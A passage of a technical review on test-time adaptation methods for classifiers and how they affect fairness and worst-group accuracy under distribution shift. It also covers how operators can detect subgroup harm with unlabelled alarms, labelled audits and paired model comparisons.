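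*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) explains how an unchanged model can become unfair. Suppose its error rates are equal across groups on images from an old scanner but differ by 20 percentage points on images from a new one. If the new scanner supplies 10% of each group's source images and 90% of each group's target images, the overall gap grows from 2 points on the source data to 18 on the target data.

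They also made all three measurements on faces, with race as the demographic attribute. They trained models to classify gender on photographs from UTKFace, then applied them to photographs from FairFace. LAFTR and CFair are existing methods of fairness training. FixMatch, the self-training method, trains the model to predict its confident pseudo-labels on altered copies of each picture, while continuing to train it on the labelled source data. The gap is the difference between racial groups in the share of correct predictions, averaged over the two classes, in percentage points.

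| | Source accuracy | Source gap | Target accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92.9% | 4.8 | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| LAFTR and self-training | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| CFair | 92.5% | 4.8 | 73.5% | 7.3 |
| CFair and self-training | 96.1% | 2.8 | 83.1% | 7.9 |

LAFTR halved the gap on the source data, but the shift to the target data left its gap almost the same as that of the model without fairness training. Self-training then added more than nine points of accuracy and moved the gap by about half a point, down in one case and up in the other. Both changes in the gap are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

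Self-training slightly worsened LAFTR's result on a second measure, the variance in accuracy across groups defined by race and gender, which rose from 6.92 to 8.21. The results also depended on the choice of image alterations. When An and colleagues used only cropping and flipping, self-training lowered the LAFTR model's gap to 6.6 points but raised the CFair model's to 9.8, with accuracy near 77% in both cases. An accuracy gain from self-training is therefore a poor guide to how the gap changes.

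### When a condition becomes more common in one group

One kind of shift leaves some fairness criteria intact. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a disease that becomes more common in one demographic group while sick and healthy people within each group look the same as before. They prove that a fixed classifier keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates in every group, so if it satisfied equalised odds before the change, it still does.

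Demographic parity is different, because the share of people who receive a positive prediction depends on how common the disease is. If π is the prevalence in a group, that share is

π · (true-positive rate) + (1 − π) · (false-positive rate)

A classifier that detects a disease with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups flags 24% of each group when prevalence is 20%. If prevalence in group A rises to 40%, it flags 38% of group A and still 24% of group B. Equalised odds still holds exactly, but the flagging rates now differ by 14 percentage points, which violates demographic parity. A positive prediction is also more likely to be correct in group A, where 84% of flagged people have the disease, compared with 67% in group B.

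Asiaee and Aryan show that a useful classifier can't satisfy demographic parity both before and after the groups' prevalences change, unless they change in one particular ratio. Their simulations matched the theory. As the shift grew, the equalised-odds gap stayed near 3 percentage points, while the demographic-parity gap rose from almost nothing to more than 20.

The theorem covers a fixed classifier, but entropy minimisation changes it, so under this kind of shift any new gap in equalised odds must come from the adaptation. New batch statistics alone could produce one. Suppose a feature averages 1 in sick people and −1 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the model predicts disease when the feature is above the batch mean. If overall prevalence rises from 20% to 40%, the batch mean moves from −0.6 to −0.2. The true-positive rate then falls from 95% to 88% and the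 false-positive rate from 34% to 21%, although the feature's distribution is unchanged among both sick and healthy people. If the feature varies more in one group than another, the two groups' rates will change by different amounts.

An operator who needs demographic parity still has to adapt, but can adjust the predicted probabilities and decision thresholds instead of the network. Asiaee and Aryan use unlabelled data to estimate the new share of positive labels in each group, correct the predicted probabilities to match, and choose thresholds that give every group the same share of positive decisions. They tested this on predicting high income from census records, which they resampled to create a shift. The gap in positive decisions between groups fell from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a simulation, the gap fell from 10.6 to 2.0 points, but the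 equalised-odds gap rose from 2.9 to about 15 points. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the probabilities reduced the demographic-parity gap nearly as much, to 2.3 points.

### Adding a fairness term to the update

Several methods try to adapt for accuracy and fairness together. The one closest to entropy minimisation comes from Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*. Their loss has three parts:

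- the ordinary loss on labelled source data;
- the entropy of predictions on target data, with more weight on examples that are rare in the source data;
- the distance between the groups' internal features on target data, which training tries to reduce.

Each example's entropy has the weight exp(−P_S/P_T), where P_S and P_T are the example's probabilities in the source and target data. The weight is close to 1 for an example that hardly ever occurs in the source data, 0.37 for one that is equally common in both, and 0.05 for one that is three times as common in the source data. Familiar examples get less weight on the reasoning that the model has already learned them from their labels. A small network learns the ratio P_S/P_T during training.

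Havaldar and colleagues prove that the source loss plus a constant ε times this weighted entropy is an upper bound on the target loss. But ε must be at least the ratio of a class's true probability to the probability the model gives it. If the model gives 2% to a class that is right 90% of the time, ε is at least 45 and the bound is very loose. The guarantee is therefore weakest for confident mistakes. In their own check, the ratio stayed below 5 for all but a few examples.

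They tested the method on four small datasets over 50 runs, with only 50 unlabelled target examples. One experiment compared the weighted entropy with plain entropy on a dataset where the task is to identify communities with high rates of violent crime. The groups are communities with and without a white majority.

| | Error rate | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 45.8% | 0.204 |
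| Weighted entropy | 34.3% | 0.359 |
| Plain entropy and feature matching | 45.7% | 0.201 |
| Weighted entropy and feature matching | 35.5% | 0.328 |

Plain entropy minimisation gave the smaller gap because its predictions were close to random, and random guessing satisfies equalised odds perfectly. A narrower gap after adaptation therefore means little unless accuracy has held up. This is the closest test we found of Tent on demographic groups, but it is not a close match, because the model also trained on labelled source data and could change all its weights.

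On census income data, with gender as the attribute, the entropy term appears to have improved fairness more than feature matching, the fairness term. Adding the weighted entropy to the other two terms lowered the error rate from 23.8% to 14.8% and the gap from 0.131 to 0.075. Adding feature matching to the other two lowered the gap from 0.091 to 0.075, a change smaller than the variation between runs. With a much larger weight on feature matching, the error rate rose to 42.3%.

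Havaldar and colleagues also studied shifts that affect only one group, which expose a weakness in feature matching. Suppose group B looks the same in source and target data, while group A has changed. Matching the groups on the target data moves A's new features on top of B's. The labelled examples in that region all come from B, so the model applies B's rule to A, even where the right rule for A is different. In this setting, adding the weighted entropy lowered the error rate from 35.9% to 31.9% and the gap from 0.076 to 0.006 on a dataset about drug use, with race as the attribute. On heart-rhythm records, the improvements were within the variation between runs.

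An and colleagues changed self-training instead. Their method, fair consistency regularisation, computes the loss separately for each combination of demographic group and pseudo-label, and gives more weight to combinations with fewer confident pseudo-labels. If one has 900 confident pseudo-labels and another has 100, their losses get weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Compared with plain self-training, this raised LAFTR's target accuracy on the faces to 85.5% and lowered its gap from 9.3 points to 5.7. CFair also became more accurate, and its gap fell from 7.9 points to 5.4. Giving every combination the same fixed weight left a gap of 7.7 points, so much of the improvement came from adjusting the weights during training.

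The theory behind this method requires the model that supplies the pseudo-labels to have an error rate below one third in every group. The method also needs labelled source data throughout and the race of each person in the target data, and Tent uses neither.

*Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* (Stan and Rostami, 2023) keeps the fairness penalty active during adaptation. Stan and Rostami train their network on source and target data to keep a second network from predicting each person's sex, and they add a term that aligns the features of the two datasets. On census income data, target accuracy rose during adaptation and the demographic-parity gap hardly changed. When they left out the alignment term, accuracy still rose but the gap grew on average.

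Alignment alone did not produce fairness. Stan and Rostami tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for predicting reoffending, by adapting a model from younger people with few convictions to older people with more. Alignment without the fairness penalty left a demographic-parity gap of 29 percentage points between the sexes, while the penalty without alignment left a gap of 1 point. Using both reduced the gap to zero, but balanced accuracy was only 53%, barely better than chance. In the smallest test, which had 50 target records, using both left a gap of 100 points, the largest possible. Stan and Rostami also used the gap on the test data to choose between models, so the reported gaps are smaller than an operator should expect on new data.

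### Tests on skin images, and what nobody seems to have tested

Adaptation without a fairness term can narrow demographic gaps too. In *Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to tell melanoma from ordinary moles and adapted them by adversarial alignment, which trains the features until a second network can't distinguish source images from target images. The source data were either one other collection of skin images, with results averaged over five such collections, or all five combined.

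AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random melanoma above a random mole. The fairness ratio is the worst-served group's result divided by the best-served group's, so 100% means equality. Each cell shows the figure without adaptation, then with it.

| Target data and groups | Source data | AUROC | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | One collection | 69.9% → 84.3% | 82.4% → 74.1% |
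| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tone | Combined | 84.0% → 92.2% | 79.6% → 87.1% |
| ISIC 2020, age | One collection | 70.9% → 71.4% | 94.1% → 95.8% |
| ISIC 2020, age | Combined | 87.8% → 87.3% | 98.7% → 99.0% |
| PAD-UFES-20, age | One collection | 65.3% → 74.0% | 83.7% → 86.0% |
| PAD-UFES-20, age | Combined | 74.9% → 76.9% | 87.1% → 88.5% |

The ratio improved in five of the six comparisons, mostly by a little. It fell only in the first row, where adaptation raised average performance the most. Performance for the worst-served skin tone may still have improved in absolute terms. For example, if the best-served group had gone from 75% to 92%, these ratios would put the worst-served group at 62% before adaptation and 68% after. The ratio between groups' true-positive rates improved in the same comparison, from 69.7% to 75.9%, so an operator's judgement of this adaptation would depend on the criterion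 used.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining sources helped because it added more varied patients. That explanation would not apply to Tent, which adapts without any source data.

We found no study on faces, skin images, chest X-rays or speech that ran Tent or a similar entropy update on a deployed model and compared error gaps between demographic groups before and after. We did not search the chest X-ray or speech literature separately, so such a study may exist.

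Chest X-rays would be a particularly informative place to test how adaptation affects subgroup error. Jones and Glocker measured how well a classifier can identify a patient's group from different kinds of medical image. For sex, the AUROC was about 98% on chest X-rays but only 64% on retinal photographs. They then labelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and trained disease classifiers on the result. Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 90%, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model could learn the right rule from the other group. Where it was higher, accuracy fell mostly for the mislabelled group. Wrong pseudo-labels for one group would presumably have a similar effect. If they missed disease in women, adapting on chest X-rays might harm mainly women, while on retinal photographs the men's correct pseudo-labels could offset much of the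 damage.

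## Protecting small groups and checking that it worked

Methods for protecting small groups during adaptation replace the missing labels with an assumption, usually about which features are core or how the mix of groups has changed. They can do harm when that assumption is wrong, which is often impossible to detect from unlabelled data but can be detected with a modest number of labels.

### Shuffling the picture

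DeYO, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, assumes that an object's shape is a core feature. It processes each picture as follows:

1. The network classifies the picture and gives its predicted class a probability.
2. DeYO cuts the picture into a grid, for example four by four, and shuffles the pieces. This destroys the outline of the bird but keeps local colours and textures, such as rippled water.
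3. The network classifies the shuffled picture, and DeYO records how far the probability of the original class has dropped.
4. The update uses the picture only if the original prediction had low entropy and the drop exceeds a threshold. Lower entropy and a larger drop both increase the picture's weight.

In the earlier example, the model gave images A and B about 90% confidence each, but its prediction for A relied mostly on the spurious feature and its prediction for B on the core one. In a linear model, shuffling amounts to setting the core feature to zero. This lowers the probability for A from 0.917 to 0.858, a drop of 0.06, and the probability for B from 0.900 to 0.599, a drop of 0.30. A threshold of 0.2 on the drop keeps B and rejects A, which no entropy threshold could do.

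The shape check helps distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones even on images without a strong spurious feature. Among heavily noisy ImageNet images with low entropy, the source model was right on 49.1% of those that passed the check and 33.5% of those that failed it. Among images with high entropy, the figures were 33.7% and 9.9%. The check requires one extra pass through the network and no extra gradient computation.

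The check is less suitable where texture matters more than shape. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some images in Office-Home and PACS depend on fine detail or texture, so the check may let unreliable predictions through. Tissue images may be another such case, but the evidence is mixed. In tests by Nielen and colleagues on images from four kinds of cancer, DeYO lowered a ResNet's balanced accuracy from 86.6% to 76.1% but raised a vision transformer's from 87.1% to 87.9%. It helped both networks on the breast tissue images from five hospitals.

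Spurious features can have shapes too. Shuffling breaks up a tree trunk behind a bird as thoroughly as the bird, so a prediction based on the trunk could pass the check. The check also depends on the features the model already uses, so if the model doesn't use shape for most waterbirds on land, few of them will pass and it will learn little from that group.

### Removing a spurious direction

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, object that DeYO "does not explicitly mitigate reliance on non-causal features". DeYO chooses better examples and relies on many updates to shift the model towards the core features. Until then, spurious features still influence the model's predictions.

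Their own method, TACT, changes the prediction directly. For each input it makes altered copies that should keep the core features and vary everything else. It then finds the directions in which the network's internal features change most across the copies, using principal component analysis, and removes those directions. If z is the feature vector and e₁ to e_m are the directions, each of length 1, the trimmed vector is

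ẑ = z − Σ (z·eᵢ) eᵢ

TACT trims the classifier's weights for each class in the same way and averages them over successive batches. The basic version doesn't take gradient steps or minimise entropy.

Suppose a waterbird on land has a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of −2, and the classifier adds them and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. The total is −1, so the prediction is wrong. If the copies differ only in their backgrounds, TACT finds the spurious direction and removes it, which makes the total 1 and the prediction right. Liu and colleagues prove that trimming corrects such a mistake when the removed part alone gives the wrong answer, the remaining part alone gives the right one, and the removed part had outweighed the remaining part.

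TACT mainly assumes that somebody can make suitable copies. For CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of demographic groups, the researchers added short sentences that mention such groups, so they had to know the spurious feature in advance. TACT raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 55.4% to 71.8%, while Tent left it unchanged and SHOT lowered it to 13.9%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs where nobody had identified the cause of the shift, general-purpose alterations raised average accuracy only from 63.0% to 63.3%.

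Alterations can also damage core features. Liu and colleagues note that their alterations change colour, which helps to identify a strawberry. They also used the true labels to choose every method's settings, including the number of directions TACT removes (from 1 to 16). An operator without labels would have to guess that number, and removing too many would also remove core features.

### Learning in reverse from doubtful predictions

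DualTTA, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, adds a second check to DeYO's. Besides shuffling the picture, it randomly changes the mean and spread of the network's early features, which alters style, such as colour and contrast, but should preserve the content. A prediction counts as likely correct if its probability drops by more than 0.4 under shuffling and by less than 0.7 under the style change. It counts as likely incorrect if both conditions are reversed. DualTTA lowers the entropy of the likely correct predictions and raises, with half the weight, the entropy of the likely incorrect ones. It ignores the remaining images.

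On 50,000 noisy ImageNet pictures, 71% of the predictions classed as likely correct were right, and 82% of those classed as likely incorrect were wrong. Average accuracy on the coloured digits was 82.1% with the full method, 80.7% without the reversed updates, 79.2% without the style check, and 74.6% without the shuffling check.

DualTTA assumes that content is core and style is spurious. This holds for the coloured digits, but not when the spurious feature is content, such as the lake behind a bird. Shuffling preserves the water's texture, and changing the colour or contrast leaves the lake recognisable, so a wrong prediction based on the lake should change little in either case. It would then belong to neither set, and DualTTA would leave it uncorrected. Where style is the core feature, as when a stain's colour indicates disease, the method could reinforce wrong predictions and weaken right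 ones.

### Pulling features towards the classifier

By the end of a network's training, the features of an image point in almost the same direction as the classifier's weights for its class. Under a dataset shift, the features of misclassified images drift towards the weights of a wrong class. NCTTA, from Chen, Du and colleagues, therefore adds a term to the entropy loss that pulls each image's features towards the weights of one or more target classes and away from the rest.

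Since the true class is unknown, the method scores every class by

(1 − α) · (closeness of the features to the class's weights) + α · (predicted probability)

where α sets the balance, and takes the highest-scoring classes as targets. Using several targets can help when there are a thousand classes and the right one is often second or third. With two classes there can be only one target. If the two weight vectors also have the same length, the nearest class is always the most probable one, so the target is just the ordinary pseudo-label.

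NCTTA assumes that the classifier's weights are good reference points, but training on a spurious correlation undermines that assumption. If the weights for "waterbird" partly encode water, pulling features towards them makes predictions depend more on water. NCTTA still had the highest worst-group accuracy in its own Waterbirds test, although its lead over DeYO (0.9 points) was smaller than the variation between DeYO's runs (2.2 points). The source model in that test already classified 71% of its worst group correctly, so most of the pseudo-labels were correct.

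### Equal weight for every predicted class

DSBR is the variant of entropy minimisation with which Nielen and colleagues prevented collapse on every pair of hospitals. It divides each image's entropy by the share of images that the model assigns to the same class. With K classes, an estimated share P(c) for predicted class c, and H for the image's entropy, the loss is

H / (K · P(c))

At Hospital 5, the model predicted "normal" for 85% of the images and "tumour" for 15%. DSBR's weights are therefore 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33, which give each class half of the weight. In the earlier calculation with invented logits, the total push at this skew was 0.060 towards "normal" and 0.029 towards "tumour". With these weights, the pushes become 0.035 and 0.098, so the update reduces the skew.

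DSBR estimates each share with a moving average over batches, and the weight given to each new batch matters when there are many classes. In one test on a vision transformer, corrupted ImageNet pictures of the same class arrived together. DSBR reached 42.2% accuracy when each new batch contributed a tenth of the average and 56.2% when it contributed a hundredth, compared with 53.0% for Tent.

The method aims to balance the predicted classes, which is a mistake if the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose 2% of the images in a screening programme show a tumour and the model predicts exactly that share. Each image predicted "tumour" then counts 49 times as much as one predicted "normal". With the same invented logits, the pushes are again 0.098 towards "tumour" and 0.035 towards "normal", so the update starts turning normal images into false alarms even though the predicted share was already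 correct. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may get worse when class frequencies shift unevenly or batches are very small relative to the number of classes.

DSBR also protects classes, which may not protect groups. The classifier described earlier, which labelled birds purely by their background, predicted both classes equally often. All the weights would equal 1, so DSBR would be identical to plain entropy minimisation.

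### Correcting for the mix of groups

*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output probabilities. It assumes that each combination of class and background looks the same as in training and that only its frequency has changed. This is the label-shift assumption applied to combinations of class and background, so Waterbirds has four labels instead of two.

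Write y for the class and z for the background. The correction divides the source model's probability for each combination by its share of the source data, multiplies by its share of the target data, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_target(y, z | image) ∝ p_source(y, z | image) · p_target(y, z) / p_source(y, z)

In this example, a bird pictured on water looks twice as much like a landbird as a waterbird. The background rules out the two combinations with land. The second column multiplies how well each combination fits the picture by its share of the source data, and the third uses equal target shares instead.

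| Combination | Source share × fit | Target share × fit |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.475 × 1 = 0.475 | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 0.025 × 2 = 0.050 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 |
| Probability of a waterbird | 0.475/0.525 = 90% | 0.25/0.75 = 33% |

The source model assigns a 90% probability to "waterbird" because 95% of the birds on water in its training data were waterbirds. If the four combinations of bird and background are equally common in the target data, the correct probability is 33%. Entropy minimisation would move the prediction from 90% towards 100%.

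The target shares are unknown, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled images with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The algorithm starts from the source shares, computes the four probabilities for every target image, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. In their experiments with coloured digits and chest X-rays, batches of 64 to 512 images were enough for useful estimates.

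The method needs group labels in training, because the model has to learn to predict class and background together, though Sun and colleagues got good results in a preliminary test with up to 90% of the background labels missing. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, which requires labelled source data that the model did not train on. Finally, the method assumes that the images within each combination of class and background do not change. Fog or a new camera, the kinds of shift Tent was designed for, would break this assumption.

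Whether the correction helps a small group depends on the target shares. If landbirds on water remain rare, the estimated shares will still favour "waterbird" for the bird in the example, which is right on average but leads to errors on the rare landbirds. Sun and colleagues therefore aimed for equal shares, without adapting to the target data, when measuring worst-group accuracy, and used estimated shares when measuring average accuracy. With equal shares, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.4%, against 85.8% for ordinary training. With estimated shares, average accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds but fell from 88.0% to 85.0% on CivilComments.

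In the chest X-ray experiments, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the second label was the patient's sex. The correction did best when sex and disease were strongly correlated in the target data, where it gains accuracy by using sex as evidence about the disease. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this violates some standards of equal treatment.

### Naming the spurious feature in words

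*Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Fairness-Aware Test-Time Prompt Tuning* (Kamalaruban, Kempton and colleagues, 2026) proposes two entropy terms with opposite signs for adapting models that classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions. The update makes the model more certain about the class, such as "waterbird" or "landbird", and less certain about the spurious attribute, such as "a lake" or "a forest".

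The source is a technical disclosure, which puts an invention on record, and its abstract reports no results. The idea assumes that somebody can name the spurious feature and that a model that is uncertain about it doesn't use it to predict the class. The second assumption is doubtful because, if the update changes only how the model represents the descriptions, "a lake" could stop matching pictures of lakes while "waterbird" still matches those pictures.

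### Two error rates from the same predictions

After choosing one of these methods, an operator still has to check whether it helped the small group, and the predictions alone can't show this. Suppose a model examines scans from 100 patients in a group and predicts that 40 are sick and 60 are healthy. The table gives two possibilities.

| | Wrong among 40 predicted sick | Wrong among 60 predicted healthy | Truly sick | Group error |
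|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 10% |
| Possibility 2 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 50% |

The scans, predictions and confidence scores are identical in both cases, so any statistic computed from them is too. The share of sick patients is also the same, so knowing it wouldn't help tell them apart. Jhawar and Wang's proof about when to adapt relies on the same kind of ambiguity.

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels must therefore assume that one of the possibilities is false. If the model were well calibrated for this group and 90% confident on average, the first possibility would be right. But adaptation can destroy calibration, and checking calibration requires labels.

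### An alarm without labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm and stated the assumption it relies on. The alarm sounds when the adapted model's average error since deployment demonstrably exceeds the source model's error on source data by more than a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. It needs labelled source examples (1,000 in the experiments) but no target labels.

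The alarm flags predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. By simple counting,

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

Only the first term on the right is known on target data. The researchers assume that, averaged over the run, the share flagged but right on target data is no larger than the same share on source data plus the share unflagged but wrong on target data. It follows that

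error rate on target data ≥ share flagged on target data − share flagged but right on source data

Suppose the source model is wrong on 10% of the labelled source examples. The alarm flags 12% of all the source examples, including 4% that the model got right. If it then flags 30% of the target predictions, the target error rate is at least 26% (30% minus 4%). This exceeds the 15% limit, so the alarm sounds. The actual method also allows for sampling error and stays valid however often the operator checks it. In the experiments, the chance of any false alarm during a run was at most 20% if the assumption held.

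Entropy minimisation raises confidence, so a fixed threshold would soon flag almost nothing. Schirmer and colleagues rerun each adapted model on the labelled source examples and choose a new threshold that best separates right predictions from wrong ones. With this correction, the alarm detected severe noise within 25 steps for every adaptation method they tested. It also caught a run in which Tent collapsed because of a high learning rate. Treating low confidence as error missed the problem in all but one of their comparisons.

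The assumption held in nearly all the tests with adapted models, but checking it requires labelled target data. The alarm also performed poorly with methods that adapt only the final layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

### Running the alarm for one group

Schirmer and colleagues monitored overall error. If a group makes up 5% of cases and its error rises from 10% to 50%, overall error rises by only 2 points, which is within the tolerance.

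Nothing in the mathematics prevents an operator from running a separate alarm for each group, treating its members as the whole stream. There are several practical difficulties:

- The operator must know who belongs to the group without using the true label. This is possible for women or for pictures with a land background, but not for waterbirds on land.
- Each group needs its own labelled source examples. In a random 1,000 images from the Waterbirds training set, only about 12 would show waterbirds on land.
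- A group that makes up 5% of the stream takes 20 times as long as the whole stream to supply the same number of cases, so its alarm will usually sound later.
- More alarms mean more false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 20% across five groups, the operator can allow each group 4%, which delays detection further.

A more serious problem is that the alarm can miss a group the model misclassifies confidently. Suppose the model is wrong on 50 of 100 group members, but the alarm flags only 6 predictions, of which 3 are right and 3 wrong. With the same source figures, the lower limit on the group's error is 6% − 4% = 2%, so the alarm doesn't go off. The assumption still holds, because the 47 unflagged mistakes only make it easier to satisfy. The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the alarm will detect harm.

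Lee and colleagues found roughly this situation in the worst group on Waterbirds, where the most confident predictions were the least accurate. So although an alarm for a group is useful, the lack of one is only weak evidence that the group is safe.

### What 200 labels can show

A labelled audit avoids these assumptions. The operator draws a random sample of the group's target data, obtains the true labels and counts the mistakes. If the accuracy is p and the sample has n members, the usual 95% margin of error is

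1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an accuracy of 65%, close to that of the source models' worst groups on Waterbirds, this gives the following margins.

| Labelled group members | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 50 labels, an operator could easily miss a loss of 8 points like the one Tent caused in some of the Waterbirds tests. The chance of detecting such a loss depends on the number of labelled cases from the group itself. If the group makes up 5% of cases, the operator would have to label about 4,000 random cases to include 200 of its members. When the group's members are known, sampling from it directly takes far fewer labels.

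### Comparing both models on the same cases

The margin shrinks if the operator keeps a frozen copy of the source model and runs both models on the same cases. Suppose the source model is right on 130 of 200 group members (65%) and the adapted model on 114 (57%). Adaptation has corrected 6 predictions and spoiled 22. If b is the number corrected and c the number spoiled, the change in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a margin of

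1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a loss of 8 points, plus or minus 5, which is clear evidence of harm. If the operator had tested the models on two separate samples of 200, the margin would have been plus or minus 9.5 points and the result would have been inconclusive.

The comparison can also reduce the number of labels needed. With two classes, the models' accuracies differ only because of cases where their predictions differ, and the operator can find those cases without labels. In the example there are 28, so labelling them gives the same estimate of the change as labelling all 200. If the models disagree at the same rate elsewhere, 200 labels would cover about 1,430 group members and reduce the margin to about 2 points. The operator still needs a random sample to measure how accurate either model is, because labelling only the disagreements can't show that.

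A third copy that uses new batch statistics but makes no entropy updates would show which of Tent's two changes caused the harm. On Waterbirds, this comparison changed the diagnosis by showing that most of the loss came from the new batch statistics.

The timing of the audit also matters because the adapted model keeps changing. Nielen and colleagues held out 20% of each medical target dataset from adaptation and tested the final model on it, because average accuracy over a run can hide a late collapse. An operator could likewise save the model at intervals and test each version on held-out cases. An operator who uses those cases to choose a learning rate or stopping point will need new ones to measure the result.

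### When nobody recorded the groups

Many datasets don't record race, sex or other group membership. The simplest remedy is to collect this information only for the audit sample, which may mean asking a few hundred people and leaving the main system unchanged.

Another option is to predict group membership from the input, but mistakes in that prediction hide part of the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B, B makes up 10% of the population, and a second classifier identifies the group correctly 90% of the time. Among every 1,000 people, the classifier labels 180 as B, 90 of whom belong to A. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, measured accuracy is 75% for predicted B and about 90% for predicted A, so a 30-point gap looks like a 15-point one. The distortion is smaller where group membership is easy to predict, as with sex on chest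 X-rays, which Sun and colleagues identified with more than 95% accuracy.

An operator can also look for harmed groups without naming them in advance. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The small overall drop could hide a large one for some patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, tests whether any subgroup above a minimum size has lost more performance than a set tolerance, with subgroups defined by the model's input features, such as age or diagnosis. If it finds evidence of such a subgroup, it tests which changes in the data could explain the loss.

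SHIFT doesn't need group records, but it does need true outcomes from both hospitals. It first tests only whether a badly affected subgroup exists, which takes less data than identifying its members. The operator has to choose the minimum subgroup size and the tolerance beforehand. With a minimum of 5%, the test could not single out a group as rare as the waterbirds on land in the training data. It can also miss a demographic group whose members don't stand out in the recorded features.

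Singh and colleagues compare one model on two populations. An operator checking an adaptation could instead compare the source and adapted models on the same labelled target cases and search for a subgroup where the adapted model does worse. Singh and colleagues did not test this use. Any such subgroup would need to be confirmed on new cases, because a search over many subgroups will find some that look bad by chance.
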